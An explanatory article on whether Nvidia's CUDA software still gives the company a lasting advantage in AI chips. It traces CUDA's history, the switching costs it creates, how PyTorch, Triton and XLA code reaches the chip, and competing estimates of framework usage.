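# Does CUDA still protect Nvidia's lead in AI?

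## What is CUDA, and what would make it a moat?

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for general computing on its chips, announced in November 2006 and released in 2007. It consists of an extension to the C and C++ programming languages, a compiler, drivers, libraries of ready-made routines, and tools for debugging and measuring speed. Many investors and commentators, as well as Nvidia's own executives, say CUDA is a main reason AI developers stay with the company. They call it a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that lets a company keep its customers and high prices despite competition. Sceptics reply that most people who build AI write in frameworks such as PyTorch, rarely use CUDA directly, and could run the same models on other chips.

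### From a model to a chip

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions, and produces about 17 million results, none of which depends on another. A central processor (CPU) has a handful of powerful cores, which suit long chains of dependent steps. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler cores that do the same calculation on different numbers at once. GPUs began as chips for drawing complex three-dimensional scenes quickly, according to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Colouring millions of pixels also involves repeating much the same calculation on different numbers.

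Accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, calls these chips the most important physical input to AI and says they cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

An accelerator runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several merged ones. The CPU copies data into the accelerator's memory and launches the kernel, and thousands of threads then execute the same code on different pieces of the data. A kernel that adds two lists of numbers is easy to write because each thread adds one pair, but a fast kernel for matrix multiplication is hard to write. It has to bring blocks of both matrices from the chip's large, slow memory into its small, fast memory and use every number many times before fetching the next block, all while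 keeping the arithmetic units busy. The best block size varies with the chip and the shape of the matrices. One correct kernel can be several times faster than another, and much of the argument about CUDA is about who does the work of making kernels fast.

Developers use accelerators for training and for inference. In training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each of billions of adjustable numbers contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats these steps many times, often on thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step. In inference, the finished model's numbers stay fixed and the chip only computes answers. A language model produces its answer one word fragment, or token, at a time. Researchers who train new kinds of model keep inventing operations and need a fast kernel for each. A company that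 serves one finished model to the public needs a known set of kernels and cares most about the cost of each answer.

Several layers of software sit between the Python code that describes a model and the chip that runs it. CUDA covers the middle layers.

| Layer | What it does | Examples on an Nvidia chip | Part of CUDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets people describe a model as a series of operators, mathematical steps such as a matrix multiplication | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | No |
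| Libraries and compilers | Supply tuned routines for the operators, or generate code for them | cuBLAS (matrix arithmetic), cuDNN (neural networks), nvcc (Nvidia's compiler), Triton, XLA | The first three are |
| Kernels | Carry out the operators on the chip | Nvidia's own, the frameworks' own, users' own | Only those that Nvidia ships |
| Driver | Loads kernels, manages the chip, makes the last translation into machine code | Nvidia's driver | Yes |
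| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | No |

Triton is a Python-like language for writing kernels. Philippe Tillet began it as a doctoral student at Harvard and developed it further at OpenAI. XLA is Google's compiler for AI models. Both can produce code for Nvidia's chips without a programmer writing any CUDA, though that code still passes through Nvidia's driver. The Chip Letter's *Happy 18th Birthday CUDA* points out that beneath the CUDA language is PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, one step above machine code. The driver can translate PTX for whichever Nvidia chip is installed, so a program compiled years ago can run on a chip that did not exist then.

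### Twenty years of CUDA

CUDA began with Brook, a language Ian Buck developed as a doctoral student at Stanford for using graphics chips (GPUs) on problems other than graphics. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and paired him with John Nickolls, its director of architecture for GPU computing, and the two turned Brook into CUDA. Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted a GPU's speed usually had to express the problem as a drawing task. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*, Buck, now a vice-president at Nvidia, credited CUDA's success to the way the team took C, which programmers already knew, and tried to change it as little as possible.

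Nvidia's leaders were determined to put CUDA in every GPU, which by Buck's account cost billions and made no money for ten years. Harvard's *NVIDIA’s Winning Platform Strategy with CUDA* recounts that the company also gave the software away and brought in future developers through university courses and training webinars. The software was of no use without Nvidia's hardware.

This investment became tied to AI in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a neural network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia GPUs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition, and *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) lists it among the examples Nvidia cites for the anniversary. Krizhevsky wrote the kernels by hand, but frameworks soon made this unnecessary for later researchers. Google released TensorFlow in 2015,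 and Facebook, now Meta, made PyTorch public in January 2017. PyTorch became the usual choice in research, largely because its code runs line by line like ordinary Python.

Both frameworks relied on Nvidia's libraries for speed. Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3* says Google and Meta let their software become so closely tied to Nvidia's chips because they kept their top engineers on projects that served their own products and revenue. It adds that Nvidia released a new version of CUDA to exploit each major generation of its hardware, and that the AI community wanted speed and gladly left that work to Nvidia. Modular sells software for running AI on several makers' chips, so it has an interest in this explanation. Google was also building its own TPU in those years, so it neglected alternatives to Nvidia only partly, if at all.

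Peddie reports that by November 2026 Nvidia counted more than 11 million developers who build on CUDA and over 1,000 libraries in its CUDA-X family. An earlier Nvidia notice for the same anniversary gave 6 million developers. A gain of five million within a year is hard to believe, so Nvidia has probably widened its definition of a CUDA developer.

### The parts of a moat

Three things could make CUDA a moat: switching costs, network effects among developers, and accumulated tuning.

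A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. For a company with its own CUDA code, that means rewriting kernels, replacing calls to Nvidia's libraries, checking that the results still agree, retraining staff, and accepting that the project may run late. Switching costs can be a problem even for a company that designs its own chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to adopting the company's AI chips.

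Suppose a rival's chip does a customer's work exactly as well as Nvidia's but costs *d* less. If switching has a one-time cost of *S* and the customer buys *N* chips, switching saves money only if *N* × *d* is greater than *S*, so the discount per chip must exceed *S*/*N*. For illustration, suppose *S* is $5 million. A buyer of 500 chips would need a discount of more than $10,000 per chip, which is a large part of an accelerator's price, while a buyer of 500,000 chips would need just over $10. Large buyers have more code to move, so their *S* is bigger, but probably not a thousand times bigger. CUDA could therefore be a strong deterrent to switching for small customers but barely deter large ones.

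If Nvidia's chip is also better, by an amount worth *v* to the customer, Nvidia can charge up to *v* + *S*/*N* more than the rival before the customer gains by leaving. An outsider sees only the total premium, and can't tell from prices alone how much of it comes from a better product and how much from the cost of switching.

Network effects arise when each new user makes a platform more valuable to the others. Computer Weekly reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described a "CUDA flywheel" at the company's GTC conference in 2026. In his account, hundreds of millions of installed GPUs and systems attract developers, their work leads to breakthroughs such as deep learning, and the breakthroughs open new markets for GPUs. Peddie notes that, for a manager choosing hardware, a large developer base makes hiring and porting faster and lowers the risk of compatibility problems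 with Nvidia's hardware.

Tuning work accumulates in libraries and in the expertise of the people who maintain them. Buck told Computer Weekly that 400 Nvidia software engineers spent four months, or more than 130 person-years, on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese language model, running on Nvidia's GB200 system. With 38 major optimisations and a four-bit number format called NVFP4, they made the model run four times as fast on the same machines, and Buck said 95% of what they learned applies to every other model. The gain was not quite "all in software", as he described it, because NVFP4's benefit depends on circuits in the GB200's Blackwell chips. The techniques named, such as merging kernels and splitting a model's matrices across several chips, are common knowledge, so a rival can use them too if it can find and pay the engineers.

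As Peddie observes, software companies that call a CUDA-X routine get this tuning without doing any of it themselves. In the sum above, it counts towards *v*, the better product, as much as towards the cost of leaving. Nvidia has to keep redoing the work, because a kernel tuned for one generation of chip seldom gets the best out of the next. Older code still runs, though, and Buck claims that this is true even of code for the first version of CUDA on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest design. New versions of CUDA do not support all old chips, and version 13 of the toolkit dropped GPUs older than the Turing generation of 2018. Chris Lattner, Modular's chief executive, sees compatibility with older code as a burden and told Business Insider that CUDA in AI is "like Microsoft Windows trying to fit onto a phone".

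### What would count as durable

If CUDA's protection is durable, buyers will keep choosing Nvidia even when an equally capable chip is in stock for less, and they will give software as the reason. Teams that try to switch will spend many months on it and end up with slower programs. New models will run well on Nvidia's chips the day they are released, and on other chips some time later. If CUDA is replaceable, a team can take a model in PyTorch, run it on another maker's chip within days, and come close to the speed the hardware allows. Buyers who can do this will switch, or at least threaten to switch to get a lower price from Nvidia. Both descriptions could be true at once for different customers.

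Market share by itself is a poor test of the moat. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm, estimated in November 2026 that Nvidia's GPUs make up 39% of the computing capacity that leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy. Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 was 83%. Both figures come from *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The comparison is between future orders from a few laboratories and past sales to all buyers. Even if the fall is real, the cause could be cheaper rival chips or a shortage of Nvidia's, with no change in the software. *S*/*N* is also tiny for these laboratories, so their leaving Nvidia would be weak evidence that a hospital or a bank would leave too.

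### Three claims that run together

Much of the dispute over CUDA comes from treating three claims as one:

- AI practitioners write CUDA.
- The frameworks that practitioners use depend on CUDA.
- Nvidia's sales depend on the practitioners' CUDA code or on the frameworks' reliance on it.

Sceptics usually attack the claim about practitioners, and they may well be right, but the other two claims can be true even if that one is false. For example, a university group might write only PyTorch. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch uses Nvidia's libraries for matrix multiplication, and nobody in the group needs to know. But if the group's model uses an unusual operator whose only fast kernel is for Nvidia's chips, the program will stop with an error on a rival's chip or run at a tenth of the speed. The group then buys Nvidia again because of CUDA, even though none of its members has ever written a line of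 it. This kind of protection could exist even if a survey showed that 99% of AI developers never write kernels.

The claim that frameworks such as PyTorch depend on CUDA can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that PyTorch uses Nvidia's software when it runs on an Nvidia chip, which is obviously true, but the same would hold for any chip and its maker's software. The stronger meaning, which is the one that matters for a moat, is that without CUDA the framework would lose operators, speed or reliability that users need. Whether it would lose them depends on the rival chip, and the answer can change with every release.

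A framework's dependence on CUDA also doesn't automatically lead to sales. Buyers might choose Nvidia for the speed of its chips, the network that links them, or its ability to deliver. BTW Media's *Jensen Huang’s long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform* reports that Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in its fiscal year 2026 but publishes no separate figure for CUDA, so its accounts don't show how much the software contributed. The count of 11 million developers doesn't show this either. It is only loose evidence for the claim about practitioners, because it covers people who build on CUDA anywhere in the stack and doesn't show how many of them write kernels. Peddie more usefully advises companies to map which parts of their own code call CUDA, because switching costs rise for any team that writes to it directly.

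### The case for each side

Sheon Han made the case for CUDA in *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, a WIRED essay published in May 2026. According to the summary *Nvidia's True Competitive Advantage Is Its CUDA Software Ecosystem, Not Its Hardware*, Han argues that Nvidia is fundamentally a software company, and that CUDA's tools, libraries and optimisation methods have become so entrenched in AI development that developers find it extremely hard to leave, even as AMD and Intel try to catch up on hardware. The argument can hold even if practitioners don't write CUDA code themselves, because people who never write a kernel still use its libraries.

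Buck's version of this position is the strongest because it would hold even if rivals copied everything CUDA now contains. Nvidia's thousands of software and kernel engineers belong to the same team that designs the chips. After a chip ships, they keep improving kernels with customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Because the chips remain programmable, a new algorithm can speed up hardware that customers already own, which would not be possible with a chip that has one model fixed into its circuits. On this view, a competitor has to match Nvidia's rate of improvement, which is harder than matching its library.

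Buck works for Nvidia, but some outsiders agree. On the day Huang resigned, Pearlman (2026) argued in *Nvidia Without Huang* that Nvidia's moat is CUDA and would outlast the company's founder. Pearlman is a computational chemist who owns no Nvidia stock and runs nearly every simulation on Nvidia hardware. That experience is good evidence of how CUDA keeps scientific users, but it applies less well to AI developers, whose code reaches the chip through PyTorch.

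Marshall Choy holds the opposite view. Choy is chief commercial officer of Rebellions, a South Korean company that makes rival AI chips, and so is no more neutral than Buck. 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026) relays Choy's argument from Business Insider. As AI work shifts from training to inference, Choy argues, companies care less about getting the highest performance and more about running AI at a profit, so they look for specialised hardware and for software that works across different chips. Once a company can change chips without rewriting its software, one of its strongest reasons to stay with CUDA weakens. Choy says CUDA "is no longer a factor" for inference and that the contest has moved to open-source software. The argument fits inference, because a company that serves one model has a limited set of kernels to replace.

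Nvidia replied that inference and AI agents only increase the need for deep optimisation of hardware and software together. Its best evidence is the DeepSeek-R1 project, because the fourfold gain came in running a finished model, where Choy considers CUDA irrelevant. Tuned software clearly still matters for that work, but it doesn't have to be Nvidia's. Choy can still be right if open-source projects and rival chip makers tune their kernels about as well as Buck's 400 engineers did.

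## How does PyTorch code reach the chip, and where does CUDA come in?

A PyTorch program can reach an Nvidia chip by two routes. In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operator as soon as Python reaches it. In compiled mode, it collects many operators and compiles them together into faster code. Both routes use Nvidia's software, but at different points, so a rival chip maker has different software to replace for each. Attention, the central calculation in most language models, can take either route.

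Attention lets each token in a text draw on information from the others. The model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Stacked up with one row per token, they form three matrices, Q, K and V, and the attention step is

softmax(QKᵀ)V

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ compares every query with every key to score each pair of tokens. Softmax turns a row of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1 by replacing each sᵢ with exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of all the values. Real models also divide the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Without that division, the whole step is one line of PyTorch, `torch.softmax(Q @ K.T, dim=-1) @ V`, where `@` means matrix multiplication.

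### Eager mode

Python evaluates `Q @ K.T` first. PyTorch swaps the rows and columns of K by changing the order in which it reads them, without moving any data. It then sends the multiplication to the dispatcher, its internal routing table. The dispatcher checks which device holds the tensors (PyTorch's name for matrices and other arrays of numbers) and whether PyTorch must record the step for training, then calls the function registered for that case. ATen, PyTorch's tensor library, defines the inputs and outputs of operators such as matrix multiplication, and each backend has its own function to compute the result.

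On an Nvidia GPU, that function calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, which picks and launches one of its many kernels to suit the matrices' shape and number format. For softmax, PyTorch uses its own open-source kernel, written in CUDA C++, then calls cuBLAS again to multiply by V. An image model would probably also call cuDNN, another closed-source Nvidia library, to slide small filters across a picture.

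Other chip makers can use the same routing. *PrivateUse1 backend*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that PyTorch reserves a slot in the dispatcher where a vendor can register a new device type, a memory allocator and its own versions of the operators. PyTorch can then place tensors on the new device just as it would on an Nvidia GPU. The vendor still has to write all the functions PyTorch will call.

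Some CUDA-specific code remains outside this slot. Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, writes that Amazon is working with the PyTorch community to remove code that ties PyTorch to particular chips. Users add more such code when they write their own operators. The example in PyTorch Conference's *How to Write C++ Extensions in 2026* (2026) gets the current CUDA stream, a queue of work for an Nvidia GPU, from PyTorch. A team moving that operator to another chip would have to change the code by hand or with a translation tool.

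Eager mode is easy to debug but wastes memory traffic. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 128 numbers in each query, key and value and two bytes per number, the queries, keys, values and result take up about 4 megabytes altogether. The score matrix has nearly 17 million entries and takes up about 34 megabytes. The first multiplication writes the scores to memory, softmax reads them and writes the weights, and the last multiplication reads the weights. These four transfers total about 134 megabytes. A language model repeats this for dozens of attention heads, which run in parallel, in each of its dozens of layers.

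A fused kernel does all three operations in one pass and never writes out the full score matrix. PyTorch offers this as a single operator, `scaled_dot_product_attention`. On an Nvidia GPU, the operator chooses among several fused kernels, including cuDNN's and FlashAttention, an open-source kernel that experts tuned by hand. A developer who calls it gets the speed without writing any CUDA. But every other chip maker now has one more PyTorch operator that it must make fast.

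### How many operators does a rival need?

*Triton for MTIA*, a paper from Meta (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), puts ATen's core at almost 200 operators and the full library at more than 540. *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (Patel, 2023) gives over 2,000. Much of the difference arises because the larger figure counts variants of an operator separately, such as a version that overwrites its input. A chip maker that wants to run ordinary PyTorch programs in eager mode therefore needs several hundred operators, many of them in more than one form.

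*State of PyTorch core* (2021) acknowledges that the work of a backend grows with the number of operators, "although usually in a very simple way". That work still adds up, because each operator has to give correct answers for several number formats, awkward matrix shapes and every combination of options, and training also needs a way to compute its gradients. Even rare operators need a version, since a single missing one can stop a model from running. If five companies maintain backends, a new PyTorch operator may need up to five implementations. Nvidia has usually had its version first. Patel writes that new operators were quickly optimised for Nvidia's chips but not for anyone else's.

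AI has begun to speed up this work. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) used language models to write ATen operators for MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. They started with the 629 operators in PyTorch's test suite and dropped those that the chip or their test system couldn't handle, such as operators on complex numbers, which left 568. For each one, a language model wrote a kernel, ran it on the chip, and used any error messages or wrong results to try again. The system produced 481 operators that passed all their tests, or 84.7% of the 568, and could go through the whole set in a few hours.

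Those tests checked correctness, not speed. Another Meta project, *KernelEvolve* (2025), produced correct kernels for 160 ATen operators on each of three hardware platforms. It compared the speed of six kernels with that of code from PyTorch's own compiler. Four were faster than the compiler's code, but the kernel for addition reached only 0.70 times its speed, up from 0.64. Covering PyTorch's operators is becoming a much smaller obstacle for new chips, but a chip that runs them all can still be too slow to be worth buying.

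### Compiled mode

A developer switches to compiled mode by passing the model to `torch.compile`. A component called TorchDynamo intercepts the Python code before it runs and records its operators in a graph. For the attention line, the graph contains a multiplication, a softmax and another multiplication.

Capturing the graph is hard because PyTorch users write ordinary Python. According to slides on PyTorch 2.0 from a University of Washington course, 20% of the models in the developers' benchmark suite did something that most graph compilers can't accept, such as converting a tensor into a plain Python number or branching on the data. When TorchDynamo reaches such code, it ends the graph, lets that part run in eager mode and starts a new graph afterwards. It also stores the conditions each graph depends on, such as tensor shapes, and captures the graph again if they change. Patel reports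 that TorchDynamo worked on over 99% of 7,000 popular PyTorch projects without changes to their code.

PyTorch then rewrites the graph using a smaller set of operators. The PyTorch documentation page *IRs* describes two such sets for backends: a core set of ATen operators, from which the others can be built, and a more basic set called Prims. Softmax, for example, breaks down into finding the largest score in each row, subtracting it to keep the exponentials from growing too large, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing each one by the total. By Patel's count, this step cuts 2,000 operators to about 250, and PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, then cuts them to about 50.

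Inductor looks for operations it can fuse. For example, it can merge the parts of a softmax into one kernel, so the intermediate results never go back to the chip's main memory. It writes the fused kernel in Triton for a GPU and in C++ for a CPU. A Triton program describes what happens to a whole block of numbers, and the Triton compiler divides the block among threads and schedules the movement of data into fast memory. For Nvidia GPUs, Triton outputs PTX, which Nvidia's closed-source assembler, ptxas, turns into machine code. Nvidia's driver then loads that code.

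The two matrix multiplications usually don't go through Triton, because Inductor still sends them to cuBLAS by default. In a slower setting, it tests several alternatives on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend* lists the alternatives as Triton, cuBLAS, CUTLASS and a new addition, CuteDSL. All except Triton are Nvidia's. CUTLASS is an open-source collection of building blocks for fast matrix kernels, and CuteDSL lets programmers use the same ideas from Python. Inductor can also recognise common ways of writing attention and replace them with PyTorch's fused operator, and compiled mode then uses the same kernels that are available in eager mode.

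Compiled mode requires much less work than eager mode from the maker of a GPU-like chip. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *How can Pytorch 2.x support different backends?*, PyTorch itself needs almost no further work to support such chips, as long as their makers integrate with Triton. A company with an unusual chip can feed the captured graph to its own compiler. Both still need some support for eager mode, because PyTorch falls back on it wherever TorchDynamo has to break the graph.

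### Several chips at once

Large models split a single attention step across many chips. A model with 64 attention heads might put eight heads on each of eight GPUs. Each GPU computes its own heads and multiplies the result by its share of the next matrix. The eight partial results then have to be added, and every GPU needs the sum.

On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch uses NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library, to exchange data between GPUs. NCCL detects which links connect the GPUs, chooses a pattern for the exchange and moves the data. In one common pattern, the chips form a ring and pass pieces of the data around it. With *N* chips, each sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the result. For 4,096 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, the result takes up 67 megabytes, and each of the eight GPUs sends about 117 megabytes. The exchange happens in every layer, and if NCCL handles it badly,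 the chips sit idle even if their kernels are good.

Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code but writes it for its own GPUs. AMD's equivalent, RCCL, keeps the same function calls, so PyTorch can use it in much the same way.

| Step | Open to anyone | Nvidia's | What a rival must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher and ATen definitions | All of it | Nothing | A device type and memory allocator |
| Kernels in eager mode | PyTorch's own kernels, many of them in CUDA C++ | cuBLAS and cuDNN, both closed | A fast matrix library and hundreds of operators |
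| TorchDynamo and Inductor | All of it | Optional matrix kernels | Triton support, or a compiler that accepts the graph |
| Triton | The language and compiler | Nothing essential before PTX | A part that generates code for its chip |
| Machine code | The description of PTX | ptxas and most of the driver, closed | An assembler and a driver |
| Exchange between chips | PyTorch's interface | NCCL, with published source code | An equivalent library for its own links |

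### TensorFlow, JAX and the route through XLA

Google's frameworks, JAX and TensorFlow, can reach the chip differently, through a compiler called XLA. JAX runs a Python function once with placeholders instead of numbers, records the operations, and passes the complete graph to XLA. The graph uses StableHLO, an open format with roughly a hundred basic operations. XLA fuses these where it can and generates code for the chip. TensorFlow also uses XLA on Google's TPUs, but on a GPU it normally runs its own kernels, and XLA is optional.

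To support JAX, a chip maker has to supply a compiler target, the part of the compiler that turns any combination of those hundred or so operations into good machine code for its chip. The chip maker doesn't need to write a separate kernel for softmax, or for whatever researchers invent next year, as long as they build it from the basic operations. But the speed of every model then depends on the compiler, and a program whose tensors change shape may have to wait while XLA recompiles it. Some JAX users still write kernels by hand, and Zhu and colleagues mention Pallas, a JAX extension for doing so.

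Google's frameworks also still depend on Nvidia's software when they use XLA to run on Nvidia's chips. XLA calls cuBLAS and cuDNN for many large operations, and the code it generates goes through PTX.

PyTorch users have long been able to use XLA through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which records operations and sends them to XLA as a graph. Google and Amazon both used this method for their chips, and both have now built something closer to ordinary PyTorch. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), announced that PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version it supported through PyTorch/XLA. Google and Meta have released TorchTPU, which InfoQ's *Google and Meta Open-Source TorchTPU to Bring Native PyTorch Support* (2026) describes as a native backend with both eager and compiled modes. Gizbot's *Google and Meta work together to challenge Nvidia in AI computing* explains that Google had tuned TPUs mainly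 for JAX and XLA, while most customers built their models in PyTorch. Google and Amazon, two of the largest chip designers, evidently decided that a compiler target wasn't enough to win over PyTorch users, though it may be less work for the chip maker.

### Did PyTorch 2.0 and Triton break CUDA's hold?

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, predicted in January 2023 that they would. His argument starts with Nvidia having increased the speed of arithmetic much more than the speed of memory. Between the A100 data-centre GPU and its successor, the H100, arithmetic became more than six times as fast, but memory only 1.65 times as fast. Even in 2018, matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in BERT, a leading language model of the time, but only 61% of the running time. Nearly all the remaining time went on small operations that mostly wait for data.

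The remedy was to fuse those small operations. Before PyTorch 2.0, that usually meant writing CUDA by hand or waiting for PyTorch to add a fused operator. Each addition made PyTorch more convenient on Nvidia's chips and harder to support on others. Patel expected PyTorch 2.0 to end this cycle. TorchDynamo would capture the graph, Inductor would fuse the operations automatically, and Triton would produce the kernels, first for Nvidia's GPUs and soon for other companies' chips. He predicted that closed-source CUDA would stop being the default software for machine learning, that Nvidia's moat would be "permanently weakened", and that buyers would choose chips more on hardware and cost.

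Triton has spread, as Patel predicted. By 2026, Zhu and colleagues were calling it the de facto standard for writing fused kernels by hand. Its open-source compiler supports AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's. Triton also runs on Intel's GPUs, and PyTorch's developers say it uses those chips' dedicated matrix units.

Patel also expected Triton to shorten the work of building a compiler for a new chip, but Meta's experience is mixed. Its MTIA chip works differently from a GPU. MTIA's cores send commands to specialised units that process whole blocks of data, and the software has to manage the chip's fast memory explicitly. Zhu and colleagues kept the part of Triton that reads the program but wrote the rest of the compiler from scratch. Their compiler is in production for about 60 types of model, where Triton kernels account for half the layers and 47% of the running time outside matrix multiplication.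 These kernels perform about as well as C++ kernels tuned by experts. Some of the fastest use additions to the language that are specific to MTIA, so they aren't portable. Meta also has far more compiler engineers than a typical chip start-up.

The prediction that Triton would match lower-level code has held up worst, since in attention Triton has fallen further behind with each new generation of Nvidia chip. The evidence comes from FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that lets researchers describe a variant of attention in a few lines of Python and then generates the fused kernel, originally in Triton. Colfax Research, which helped to write a faster version, found that on Ampere, the generation of the A100, the Triton kernels came within 90% of FlashAttention-2, the best hand-tuned kernel for those chips. On Hopper, the next generation, they reached only about 60% of the speed of FlashAttention-3,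 according to a talk at the PyTorch Conference (2026), and the gap "widened dramatically" on Blackwell.

PyTorch's developers closed much of this gap by generating CuteDSL code instead of Triton. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports speeds 1.2 to 3.2 times those of the Triton version on Hopper and Blackwell when attention is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. Hopper and Blackwell can move data and multiply matrices at the same time, and Blackwell adds a new memory for its matrix units. A kernel has to coordinate its use of these features closely to reach full speed, but Triton was designed to hide such details from the programmer. Attention is a demanding case, so these results are weak evidence about the simple fused operations that Inductor mostly writes in Triton.

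FlexAttention users didn't have to learn CuteDSL, because they still write the same Python. Their code is as portable as before, but its fastest version now depends on a tool that Nvidia makes for its own chips. Patel's argument had the same problem. He counted it as progress that Triton could bypass cuBLAS in favour of open-source libraries such as CUTLASS, but CUTLASS is also Nvidia's and is of little use on other companies' GPUs. Patel also asked why Nvidia wasn't building a simpler CUDA for machine learning researchers. Nvidia has since built two, CuteDSL and cuTile. cuTile is a Python language for working on blocks of data, much as Triton does.

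Triton runs on AMD's chips, but how fast it runs there is less clear. A kernel that compiles for both makers' chips may still need separate tuning for each. AMD's own kernel library, AITER, combines Triton kernels with others written in C++ and assembly language, so AMD's engineers evidently don't consider Triton sufficient for everything. Patel's case is therefore strongest for the many small operations around the matrix multiplications, where a rival with a good Triton compiler no longer has to copy years of Nvidia's work. For the multiplications themselves and for attention, which take up much of a language model's running time, the rival still needs experts, either its own or from outside.

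### How many people use PyTorch?

Three publications from 2026 give 85% as PyTorch's share, but of different things. TechCrunch published an estimate in October that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. That month, Schultz wrote on Amazon's website that 85% of AI researchers and developers write their code in PyTorch. In May, the toolmaker JetBrains published a guide, *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (2026), which gave 85% as PyTorch's share of deep learning papers at top AI conferences. Neither Schultz nor JetBrains gives a source.

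The version about papers is probably the original, because people can actually count papers and because it fits an older figure. *The PyTorch Foundation*, a Weights & Biases article about PyTorch's 2022 move to the Linux Foundation, put the framework in over 80% of work submitted to major machine learning conferences. If the version about papers did come first, people later restated it as a statistic about developers and then as one about applications. Papers are a poor guide to either, since PyTorch is most popular among researchers.

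Other figures are lower. Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) reports that 63% of training models and 70% of research implementations use PyTorch. Meta created PyTorch, so it has no reason to understate the framework's popularity. Some sources put TensorFlow ahead. JetBrains gives it 37% of the market against PyTorch's 25%, and in a March 2026 IT Brand Pulse survey, 37.8% of respondents voted TensorFlow the market leader, while 31.9% chose PyTorch. Such votes measure a brand's reputation more than its use. Market share measured by counting companies can also mislead, because it gives an old image classifier at a small firm the same weight as a new language model at a large laboratory.

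These figures support the sceptics' claim that most AI developers work in a framework rather than in CUDA, but they don't measure how much the frameworks rely on Nvidia's libraries. The most useful figure for judging the effect on Nvidia's sales would weight each framework by the number of chips its users buy. By that measure, PyTorch's share could be well below 85%, because Google, one of the largest users of AI chips, trains its main models in JAX.

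## Who still writes code at CUDA's level, and what does it gain them?

Most PyTorch users never write a kernel, but their models' speed depends on the few people who do. These people work mainly at Nvidia, at the labs that train the largest models, on open-source serving engines, and in academic groups whose calculations the standard frameworks don't cover.

### The kernel writers

Nvidia probably employs the most people who write code at this level, since Buck describes thousands of software and kernel engineers there. Laboratories such as DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have smaller teams that write kernels when a new model needs an operation that no library runs well. Serving engines such as vLLM, which run a trained language model for many users at once, have to solve problems that don't arise in training. For example, vLLM has its own attention kernel, which reads the keys and values of earlier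 tokens from scattered blocks of memory so that one chip can hold more conversations.

Atomistic machine learning, which uses neural networks to predict how the atoms in a molecule or material behave, relies on unusual operations. If a molecule rotates, the predicted forces on its atoms have to rotate with it. Many models guarantee this with an equivariant tensor product, an operation PyTorch doesn't supply. They also need lists of each atom's neighbours and special sums for long-range electrical forces. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing libraries that research groups have written for such operations, and reports that the speed of the same algorithm can vary tenfold with the implementation.

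There seems to be no public count of kernel writers. 凤凰网 reports Lattner's view that chip software is a niche field, usually left to top engineers. Nvidia's figure of 11 million CUDA developers doesn't measure this group, because it includes people who only call CUDA's libraries and people outside AI, such as scientists who run simulations. Library users seem to be growing in number, as Ankit Patel, Nvidia's vice-president for its developer ecosystem, says developers increasingly use CUDA's libraries to build AI applications. Even if 10,000 people wrote production kernels for AI, which is only a guess, they would make up less than 0.1% of the 11 million.

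### Why a hand-written kernel pays

A good kernel can save a lot of memory traffic in attention. Doubling the earlier example from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens quadruples the score matrix, to 134 megabytes for one attention head. Without fusion, the GPU writes and reads both the scores and the softmax weights, which moves 4 × 134, or about 537 megabytes.

The queries, keys, values and result together take up 8.4 megabytes. Ideally, a fused kernel moves only these, which is 1/64 of the traffic without fusion. In general, for *N* tokens and *d* numbers per query (128 here), fusion cuts the traffic by a factor of *N*/*d*, so it saves more on longer texts.

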